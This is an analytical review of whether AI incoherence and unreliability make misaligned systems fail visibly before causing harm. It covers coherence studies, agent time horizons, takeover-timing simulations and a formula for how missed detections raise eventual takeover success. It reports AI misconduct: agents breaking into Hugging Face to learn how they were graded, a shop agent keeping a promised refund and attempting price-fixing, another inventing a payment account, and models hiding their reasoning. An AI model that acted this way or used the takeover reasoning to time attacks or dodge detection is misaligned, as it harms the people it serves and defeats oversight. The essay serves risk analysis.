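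A better argument for the study's relevance starts from the expectation, common among people who worry about AI, that abilities carry over to new situations more easily than good aims do. If that is right, a very capable AI should fail by competently pursuing the wrong thing again and again, which would appear as bias. If most errors are variance instead, that is some evidence against this expectation. The evidence is weak so far, because an exam question gives a model little opportunity to pursue a goal of its own.

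Hägele and colleagues also argued from theory that, of all the ways a complicated system could behave over time, only a vanishingly small share amount to pursuing one fixed goal. RobertM answered that the same is true of writing grammatical English, which language models do very well because developers train them to. The author who replied agreed that developers have to work for almost any useful property, but said that AI companies work to reduce a model's total error and pay no particular attention to how it divides between bias and variance.

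*The Hot Mess of AI* distinguishes two kinds of bias: a model's failure to learn its training objective, and a mismatch between that objective and what the developers wanted. If the objective is wrong, the second kind would dominate as other errors shrink. The authors therefore recommend relatively more research on reward hacking. Even if they are right about everything else, their results give no reason to expect a model trained to please its grader, or one that takes up wireheading, to become less consistent in that behavior.

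"Incoherence" may also cover several different problems. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* describes an agent that reads an important warning early and loses track of it, one that never looks for the warning, and one that understands the danger but acts wrongly anyway. Repeating the warning just before the decision should correct the first agent, and a prompt to check for warnings should correct the second. The post predicts that losing track is the most common failure in long tasks, but it reports no experiment. If the prediction is right, much of the incoherence is a failure to connect memory to action, and developers may be able to fix it without changing the model's aims.

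### Other ways to measure coherence

In October, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, examined the original data again and found a problem with how the ratio works on multiple-choice tests. The study's formula compares each answer with a kind of average that ends up almost entirely on the model's most common answer. If m is the share of attempts that give the most common answer and g is the share that give the correct one, then for a single question

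incoherence ≈ (1 − m) ÷ (1 − g).

Whenever the most common answer is correct, m equals g and incoherence is about 1, even if the model is rarely wrong. Graham and colleagues used the study's code to score invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question.

| Correct answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 |
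| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore counts as more incoherent than one that guesses.

Across a whole test, incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model attempts two questions ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to the first and gets the second right eight times, so it departs from its usual answer twice and is wrong 12 times, for an incoherence of 17%. A larger model always gets the first question right and gets the second right nine times. Its one mistake is also its one departure from its usual answer, so its incoherence is 100%. Having fewer consistently wrong answers could alone produce the apparent rise in incoherence with model size.

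Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, both on these questions and on GPQA. So larger models answer more consistently, even where variance makes up more of their remaining error. The re-analysis does not test the finding about longer reasoning.

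The same researchers also wrote 175 questions that leave little excuse for contradictory answers, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another AI model grouped the answers into incompatible positions. The 16 ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic held an average of 1.06 positions per question, where 1 means perfect consistency. However, the companies had probably trained them on much the same issues, and consistent short answers don't guarantee consistent behaviour over months of work.

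Models with narrow extra training did far worse. The researchers trained one on another team's examples of code with unmentioned security flaws, and its answers were equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions per question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Another model, trained on details that fit Adolf Hitler's life, often identified itself as Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?"

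This is good evidence for premise 2, because narrow training in one bad habit damaged the model's picture of itself and of the people it was talking to. But when the researchers gave two politically slanted models equal amounts of ordinary training data, the models' consistency returned to normal. The two least coherent models had also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a mathematics test, so in them coherence and ability fell together. Safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for dangerous AI, but a system that acquired a bad aim during broad training could be much more coherent than they are.

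*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models gave more consistent answers to different wordings of the same question. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also more consistent, but even they often changed their answers.

The evidence about preferences is less clear. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models had more consistent preferences. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found no support for that trend in 16 models. They offered the models options that improved in small steps and checked whether the models' preference grew with each improvement. On average, it grew at every step in only 58% of the comparisons, although the choices followed the right order fairly closely overall. With reasoning switched off, the rate was 25% for the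 smallest GPT-5.4 model, 54% for the middle one and 41% for the largest.

Developers can train models to be more coherent rather than wait for coherence to emerge from size. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* describes training that rewards a model for behaving the same way when only an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to improve coherence, because customers have little use for an agent that forgets what it is doing. Several of these measures of coherence now increase with intelligence. In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein wrote that people should treat such a trend as a warning sign that the more frightening kind of misalignment was becoming possible.

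### Ability multiplied by coherence

Even if coherence does fall, a more capable system can still become more effective. Sohl-Dickstein raised this possibility himself and suggested that

effective ability ≈ capability × the fraction of it that the system uses coherently.

Effective ability here is capability multiplied by the fraction of it used coherently, so a more capable system can achieve more even if it is less coherent. To take illustrative numbers, a system with a capability of 10 that uses 90% of it coherently has an effective ability of 9, while one with a capability of 100 that uses only 30% coherently has an effective ability of 30. When capability grows tenfold, effective ability falls only if the coherent fraction drops to less than a tenth of what it was. Sohl-Dickstein called for experiments that would measure effective ability directly.

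Several critics of the survey thought that influence on the world mattered more than coherence. However confused their goals may be, people build roads and helicopters, and no other animal does. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* summarised it as arguing that only a more coherent agent can harm another agent, that powerful agents are less coherent, and that the weak therefore have nothing to fear from the powerful. By that reasoning, crows would be safe from people. Another critic imagined giving almost unlimited power to the US Congress, which the raters considered one of the least coherent institutions. Congress would presumably still try to keep that power.

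The formula assumes that incoherent effort is wasted but does no harm. If the second system spent 70% of its ability undoing the work of the other 30%, it would achieve nothing. The damage from incoherence also depends on the task. A very capable but incoherent system could get a great deal done in AI research or programming, where it can discard its failed attempts. A secret attempt to take control leaves far less room for error, because one careless message could expose it, and greater capability elsewhere would not undo that.

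## How long present AI agents work before they fail

Whether an AI can carry out a plan that leaves little room for error depends on how often it makes mistakes, which researchers have been measuring since early 2025. Their results are the most direct test of premise 3, which requires an AI to keep working in the open world for as long as a harmful plan takes. At the start, the best agents could rarely finish a job that takes a person an afternoon, but the best now finish some that take a person a week.

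### Task length in human time

An AI agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it.

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
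2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The curve falls as tasks get longer.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, because the agent has to succeed more often.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs, since agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Length is only a rough guide to difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On every attempt at tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded at about a third and failed at another third, with mixed results on the rest.

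METR's original study found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 59 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

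In November Kinniment and colleagues published new measurements that include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The week-long figure presumably uses the usual standard of 50% success. If a working week is 40 hours, AI reached the top of Cotra's range a month early. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year, compared with a little over three if it doubles every seven months.

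The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short. Only METR has the data to check this.

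Estimates are least certain for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this task set.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by ten doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI models to convert human time into difficulty for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early progress look less impressive, but it can't explain the speed of recent progress, because the leading models had passed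 30 minutes by early 2025.

### A constant chance of failure

It may seem odd that an agent can do a day's work but not two days' work, since two days' work is one day's work done twice. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of the task, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls with task length just as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. If T is that horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

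S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate p, which is T × log(p) ÷ log(0.5). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 24 hours, or three working days of programming, the 80% horizon is about 7.7 hours and the 99% horizon is 21 minutes. Each further nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, so the 99.9% horizon is about two minutes.

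This is the series rule applied to minutes of work instead of parts. It would apply exactly if a long task were a chain of steps, the agent had to get every step right, and it never recovered from a mistake.

Ord found that the formula fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. The formula predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, but the ratio was a little lower for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 0.25. For GPT-5 it was 0.18, going by the figures that tdo (2025) gives in *tdko's Shortform*. The formula fitted people even less well. About half of METR's professionals succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, so with a constant chance of failure only about 0.4% would succeed at twelve-hour tasks, but more than 20% did.

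By February 2026 Ord had given up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a number k that lets the chance of failure change during the task:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

When k is 1, this is the old formula. When k is below 1, the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found that k is about 0.6 for AI models and about 0.37 for people. The table applies these values to three workers who each have a 50% horizon of 24 hours.

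| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agent (k = 0.6) | Person (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 hours | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 24 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 240 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The bottom row matters most to a sceptic, because the revised formula gives this agent about one chance in sixteen of completing a task of six working weeks, which Ord's original formula makes practically impossible. On short tasks, the agent is less dependable than Ord first thought, and its 99% horizon drops from 21 minutes to a little over one minute. But METR's curve, which fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, implies a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are deeply uncertain. That is a problem because much useful work requires such reliability, as would most plans that people would stop if they noticed them.

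The value of k has barely changed as models have improved. Failure has instead become less likely at every point in a task, and the failure curves of agents and people still differ in shape.

A falling failure rate could mean that agents notice their mistakes and recover, but it could just as easily come from mixing easy tasks with hard ones, as Ord pointed out in the first paper. An agent that never fails at half of all tasks and always fails at the other half, whatever their length, would have a 50% success rate on both short and long tasks without ever recovering from a mistake. GPT-5's results look partly like this, with a third of tasks always solved and a third never solved. To find out whether agents recover, researchers have to examine what they do during a task.

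### What goes wrong in the middle

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues tested how long models could keep carrying out a task that required no planning or knowledge. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, they told it which words to look up, and it had to add their numbers to a running total. Models that did a single turn almost perfectly still lost track of the total after many turns.

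The researchers then edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong. The more mistakes the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another, apparently because a language model continues the text it is given, and errors in that text make further errors more likely. Making the models larger did not fix this, but training them to reason before they answer largely did. GPT-5 carried out more than a thousand steps in one go.

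Unless this effect is corrected, each error makes the next more likely, so the model gets worse over a long task instead of recovering. The experiment therefore supports premise 3 for the models of 2024, but much less for the reasoning models that developers now use as agents.

Sinha and colleagues also explain why small improvements in accuracy can matter so much. If every step must succeed and each succeeds with probability p, an agent has an even chance of completing log(0.5) ÷ log(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. On a short test the two agents differ by less than one percentage point, which hardly anybody would notice, so short tests may give little warning of a large increase in how long agents can work.

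Meyerson and colleagues went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of the model, which saw the current position but not the history, so old mistakes could not affect new answers. They discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these tended to come from faulty reasoning. They counted each remaining answer as a vote and kept sampling until one move was three votes ahead of any other.

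The voting is what makes this possible. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the right move gets three votes ahead first with probability at least

p³ ÷ (p³ + (1 − p)³).

If a model is right 99.8% of the time, the chance that a wrong move wins the vote is about one in 124 million. The chance of any wrong move over the whole puzzle is less than 1%. Without voting, the same model would make a wrong move about once every 500 moves.

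So an agent can complete a million steps without failing, even if its individual steps are only moderately reliable. But the researchers supplied the method for solving the puzzle, and each move had one right answer that depended only on the current position. METR would probably not call this a long task. By its definition, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas debugging a complicated program is long because each repair uncovers problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A plan to deceive a government resembles the debugging, because nobody has a list of its steps beforehand.

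*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser et al., 2026) measures reliability separately from average success rate and splits it into four parts: whether an agent gets the same result when it tries again, whether it copes with small changes in its instructions or tools, whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and how bad its failures are. Across 14 models tested on a set of research questions and a set of customer service tasks, accuracy rose steadily over about 18 months of releases, but reliability improved only a little.

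This inconsistency is good evidence for the sceptic, but it is a serious fault only when an agent gets one attempt, and a minor one when it gets several. Suppose two agents each succeed at 60% of 100 tasks, one by always completing the same 60 and the other by having a 60% chance at each. With one attempt per task, a customer would prefer the first, because its failures are predictable. If the agents can check their work and try three times, the first still completes 60 tasks, while the second completes about 94.

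### Agents that run shops

Running a business requires an agent to pursue a single aim through months of decisions, with no set of correct answers. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulated business called Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine. It orders stock by email, sets prices, refills the machine and pays a $2 daily fee.

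The best model in the first study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model failed in some runs. In one, Claude believed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, failed to restock, and decided to close the business. The simulation kept charging the daily fee, and Claude tried to report this to the FBI as a financial crime. Failures usually began when the agent misread an ordinary event and then acted on the mistake. Lack of working memory was not the main cause, since the failures did not coincide with it filling up.

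Those breakdowns are a poor guide to later models. On a harder version of the test that simulates a full year, Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 the following February. That is still far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thought a good strategy could earn. Opus 4.6 was steadier and also more ruthless. It promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and it tried to fix prices with competing agents.

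In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Around 1 April it insisted that it was a person and would deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

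Anthropic reported that by December 2025 newer models had nearly eliminated the weeks in which the shop lost money. The models were better, but much of the improvement came from routine changes, such as keeping proper records of costs and requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. An AI "chief executive" that Anthropic appointed to supervise the shopkeeper helped much less. The teams of programmers had also gained more from written procedures than from extra agents.

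The agent running the shop remained easy to fool. When Anthropic lent a version of the shop to *The Wall Street Journal*, reporters talked the agent into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The reporters wanted it to fail and kept trying new stories until one worked. This was a small, good-humoured version of the situation described in premise 3. The newest models have had another year of training since then and may well be harder to fool.

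### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's main tasks come with clear instructions and everything the agent needs, and a program can score the result. The original set also involved no other agents and put few limits on resources. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests on it.

The November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer quickly, so these abilities have unsurprisingly lagged.

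Results from inside AI companies are also mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a November study by OpenAI, described in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of complex programming jobs for inference (running a trained model). Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

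In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that these figures discredit forecasts based on time horizons. He puts the 80% horizon for real work at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Public benchmarks give the same models horizons 33 and 41 times as long, or more than six hours. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

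The gap is large, but an 80% horizon can mislead when work is messy. Suppose an agent can't do a quarter of the jobs in an office at any length, because the request is too vague or the agent lacks a password. Even if it did all the others perfectly, including jobs that take a month, its 80% horizon would be zero. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolations from a general index of ability, not measurements by METR. His comparison shows that companies can't yet leave ordinary work to agents unsupervised. It is weaker evidence about the longest job an agent could finish if someone, or the agent itself, picked a suitable one.

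Reliability on tidy tasks is improving very quickly. METR has found much the same trend at 80% success as at 50% success, and expects it to hold at higher levels. If it does, and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, an agent's 80% horizon reaches any given length six to ten months after its 50% horizon does, and its 99% horizon about two to three years after. The shorter delays assume that k is 1, and the longer ones that k is 0.6.

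An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and k at 0.6 has less than a 1% chance of completing a job that needs 1,000 hours of skilled work, about half a working year. After another year of tenfold growth in the horizon, the chance would be about 30%. Nobody has tested agents on jobs nearly that long, so these estimates extrapolate far beyond the data. Still, sceptics who defend premise 3 on the grounds that agents break down in long tasks are relying on a limitation that may disappear within two years, at least in programming.

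The premise is much safer to assume when a plan depends on people, because an agent can't take back a message that has made someone suspicious. No benchmark yet tests an agent over months of work against people who know what it is doing and want to stop it.

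## Whether a flawed system fails before it does harm

An agent that breaks down partway through a harmful plan gives people a warning if it breaks down before doing harm and where they can see it. Premise 4 is that flawed systems usually fail this way. The careful sceptic predicts that warnings will come before any large harm, and that prediction depends on this premise.

### Two thresholds

titotal gives the fullest defence of premise 4. An AI has to reach one level of ability to escape its developers' control and attack, and a much higher one to win. A computer copy of Bobby Fischer's brain, for example, would count as general AI, but titotal doesn't believe it could take over the world. It could still try. If many systems can attempt a takeover before any can succeed, some will try and fail. People can then study those systems, or use them against later and more dangerous ones.

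One commenter thought systems between the two thresholds might produce valuable safety research, because an AI pretending to be helpful would have to do good work to keep up the pretence. The commenter gave at least a 10% chance that an AI could be very good at this research and still be unable to take over.

titotal tested the order of events with a simulation of a thousand AIs that secretly want to take over. Each estimates how many years of preparation would give it an 80% chance of success. The right answer is ten, and the estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two, so about two-thirds of them fall between eight and twelve. Each AI attacks when its own estimate runs out. The first attack therefore comes from the most overconfident AI, most often after a little less than four years, when it is nowhere near ready. With ten AIs, the most likely time is about seven and a half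 years. With three, there is one chance in eight that nobody attacks too soon.

This works because the thousand AIs make separate mistakes. A thousand copies of one model would probably make much the same mistake, and if they all shared a single estimate, they would be no more likely to attack early than one AI. The simulation therefore needs many different systems, but a handful of companies build the strongest models and run many copies of each.

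The result is also sensitive to how fast AI improves. In another version, new AIs appeared over 50 years while the preparation time needed for a takeover fell from 100 years to one. The early AIs' plans took so long that later, more accurate AIs overtook them, and the first AI to attack was ready when it did. When titotal lowered the starting preparation time from 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again.

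### How long the gap might last

Failed attempts are of little use if the next system succeeds before people react. Critics pointed out that AI has sometimes gone from good to unbeatable within months. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European Go champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

titotal replied that a Go program can play millions of games against itself, but nobody can practise taking over the world that way. Driverless cars are a better comparison, because developers had to collect experience at the speed of real traffic and kept meeting freak events. Waymo's trouble with freeway work zones, after more than a decade of development, supports this.

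Time horizons, the lengths of tasks that AIs can complete, allow a rough estimate of the gap. Suppose a successful takeover requires an AI to complete tasks 100 times as long as an attempt does. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the gap lasts almost four years. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as it has recently, the gap lasts two years. But those rates come mainly from programming tasks, and the horizon for work that depends on other people's reactions may grow far more slowly.

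Another critic accepted that the first version of an advanced AI would be a mess, but argued that developers would keep fixing its flaws, and that the first version to work well enough to do anything serious would also work well enough to be a threat. In reply, titotal argued that nobody would debug the geopolitical judgement of an AI built to make paperclips. This answer again depends on training staying narrow, so it is less convincing now that companies sell one general model for many kinds of work than it was in 2023.

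A more serious objection is that an AI may know its own weaknesses. titotal pointed out that a robot that had read every manual on backflips would still fall over on its first try. A critic replied that the robot would expect to fall and would choose a plan without backflips. titotal doubts that such plans exist, because no training data covers a secret worldwide conspiracy, so at some point the AI has to do something it has never practised, involving many unpredictable people, without knowing whether it will work.

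The AI could also wait until it is better prepared. Even people who don't care about hurting others tend to hold back until they think they can get away with it. titotal answers that competition among AIs, and the risk that people will shut the AI down while it waits, would push it to act early. Suppose an attempt now has a 1% chance of success and an attempt in two years would have a 50% chance. If the AI cares only about succeeding, it does better to wait unless these pressures reduce its chance of still being able to try in two years to below 2%.

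So competition alone would rarely push a well-informed AI into a hopeless takeover attempt, although developers replace their models so often that an AI might think it very unlikely to last two years. The early failures that titotal expects would come mostly from AIs that misjudge their chances of success. They could also come from AIs that aren't trying to take over, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Titotal expected warnings from AIs like these and from people who misuse AI for smaller goals, such as robbing a company.

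### If failed attempts go unnoticed

The gap between the thresholds protects people only if they notice a failed attempt and stop the AI from making another. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, people catch the AI and end its attempts with probability d, and otherwise it tries again. Each attempt then has three possible results:

- the AI succeeds, with probability p
- it fails and people stop it, with probability (1 − p)d
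- it fails and tries again, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d).

Trying again leads back to the same odds, so only the first two results can end the sequence. The chance that it ends in success is

P(eventual success) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)d).

The table gives this chance for different values of p and d.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds (p) | People catch 50% of failures | People catch 10% | People catch 1% |
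|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% | 92% |

If an AI has a 1% chance of doing harm on each attempt (p), it is very unlikely ever to succeed when people catch half of its failures (d), but it has an even chance of eventually succeeding when they catch only one in a hundred. A sceptic therefore can't infer safety from a low p alone. When p and d are both small, the risk depends mostly on their ratio, so halving d raises it about as much as doubling p.

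The formula assumes that the AI can make unlimited attempts. With p and d both at 1%, it takes about 50 attempts on average before the AI succeeds or people stop it. If it could make only ten, its chance of success would be 9% instead of 50%. Many harmful plans would need rare opportunities or a lot of money, which would limit the number of attempts.

It also assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. The 1% could instead be the chance that the model's plan is sound, with an unsound plan failing every time. In that case, the chance of eventual success stays at 1% however many times the model tries and however few failures people catch.

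Copies also affect d. If a company withdraws a model after catching one copy, that discovery ends the attempts of every copy. If it switches off only the copy it caught, the others can continue.

An AI that learns between attempts is much more dangerous, because it can improve after failures that people miss and therefore can't learn from. Suppose its chance of success doubles after each missed failure, from 1% to 2% to 4% and so on up to 100%. If people catch half of the failures, its chance of eventual success is 6%, compared with 2% for an AI that doesn't learn. If they catch a tenth, the chance is 59% compared with 9%, because the AI usually learns from several more failures before anyone stops it.

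Greater ability may also raise p while lowering d. If p rises from 1% to 5% and d falls from 50% to 10%, the chance of eventual success rises from 2% to 34%. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, quotes a researcher who expects models smarter than people to be able to "trick us successfully". Her sources at the companies said that the most advanced internal models already sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning.

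Catching failures gives little protection against an AI that waits until it is likely to succeed. If its first attempt has an 80% chance of success, it will succeed at least 80% of the time even if people catch every failure. To stop such an AI, people would have to discover its aims or preparations before it acts.

Nobody has a good estimate of d, but the break-in at Hugging Face shows how much it can depend on what people monitor. 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that researchers at OpenAI took about a week to discover what had happened. OpenAI already had tools that could have detected what the model intended to do, but had underestimated the model and did not use them in that test. It has since extended its monitoring. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that the new system should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of spotting suspicious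 activity, and that it needs about a fifth of the computing power used by the model runs it monitors.

### Failing early and failing safely

Even an obvious failure may happen too fast for anyone to limit the damage. Knight Capital's trading software, which MIRI cited in its reply to Brooks, went wrong as soon as the market opened and nearly destroyed the firm in 45 minutes. The most detailed account is an order from the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, titled *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

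Knight's router, a program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had used a counter to detect when an order had been filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether the old code still worked.

In July 2012 Knight was installing new code on the router's eight servers for a trading scheme that would begin on 1 August. The new code reused a signal that had once switched on the old code. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the installation.

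1. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
2. The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the signal switched on the old code, which kept on trading because it no longer had a counter to stop it.
3. Another part of Knight's system registered that it had filled the customers' orders, but did not pass this on to the router.
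4. Staff tried to solve the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers. The old code then started running on those servers too.

By the time Knight stopped the router, it had turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading. Investors saved it from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor, Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

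The third step is a clear example of premise 2, because the system had the information that would have stopped the trading but the router never received it. The failure also fits the first half of premise 4, because it was early, visible and ruinous for the system's owner. But it did not stop the system. The router kept working at full speed until people turned it off, and the SEC wrote that speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". One of their attempts to repair the router made the problem worse.

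Most of the loss fell on Knight, but other traders were affected too. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%, so some traders got worse prices and others got better ones. The damage was limited because the router could only buy and sell shares, and Knight's staff could disconnect it. A fast system that controlled something harder to reverse than a portfolio of shares could do permanent damage in 45 minutes.

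Some pathogens do great harm without lasting success. Rabies is almost always fatal in people once symptoms appear, and they almost never pass it on, but it still kills tens of thousands of them every year. In 1950 the Australian authorities released the myxoma virus to control rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Killing rabbits so quickly limited the virus's spread, because mosquitoes pick it up from live rabbits. Milder strains largely replaced the original within a few years, but hundreds of millions of rabbits had already died by then.

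Even if an AI broke down only after doing harm, its breakdown might let people recover from a loss of control, but not from mass death. An AI that caused mass death and then destroyed itself might have failed at its own goal, but its failure would not undo the deaths. The same goes for an agent that only wants to protect its own reward, if it does its damage while making itself secure.

### How AI companies responded to the warnings of 2026

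An early, harmless failure is useful only if people act on it. titotal expects them to react strongly, because the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and led to decades of airport security, and the Chernobyl disaster held back nuclear power for decades. But titotal concedes that a laughably bad first attempt could make people complacent.

Knight had reacted too narrowly to an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks forgot to stop using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders, and ten months later it lost about 60 times as much.

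AI companies had a series of warnings in the second half of 2026. One was OpenAI's accidental hack of Hugging Face in July, which Hugging Face's chief executive called "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026). It should not have been a complete surprise, because expert assessments and tests of hacking ability had already indicated that leading models could carry out this kind of attack (Barry, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI reacted after the attack had happened.

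In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI responded more broadly than Knight, extending its monitoring to all training and testing of models above a certain level. The response was also brief, at least for Astra, which OpenAI had released by 11 September. 刘 reports that some readers asked how outsiders could tell a pause for safety from a training run that was going badly.

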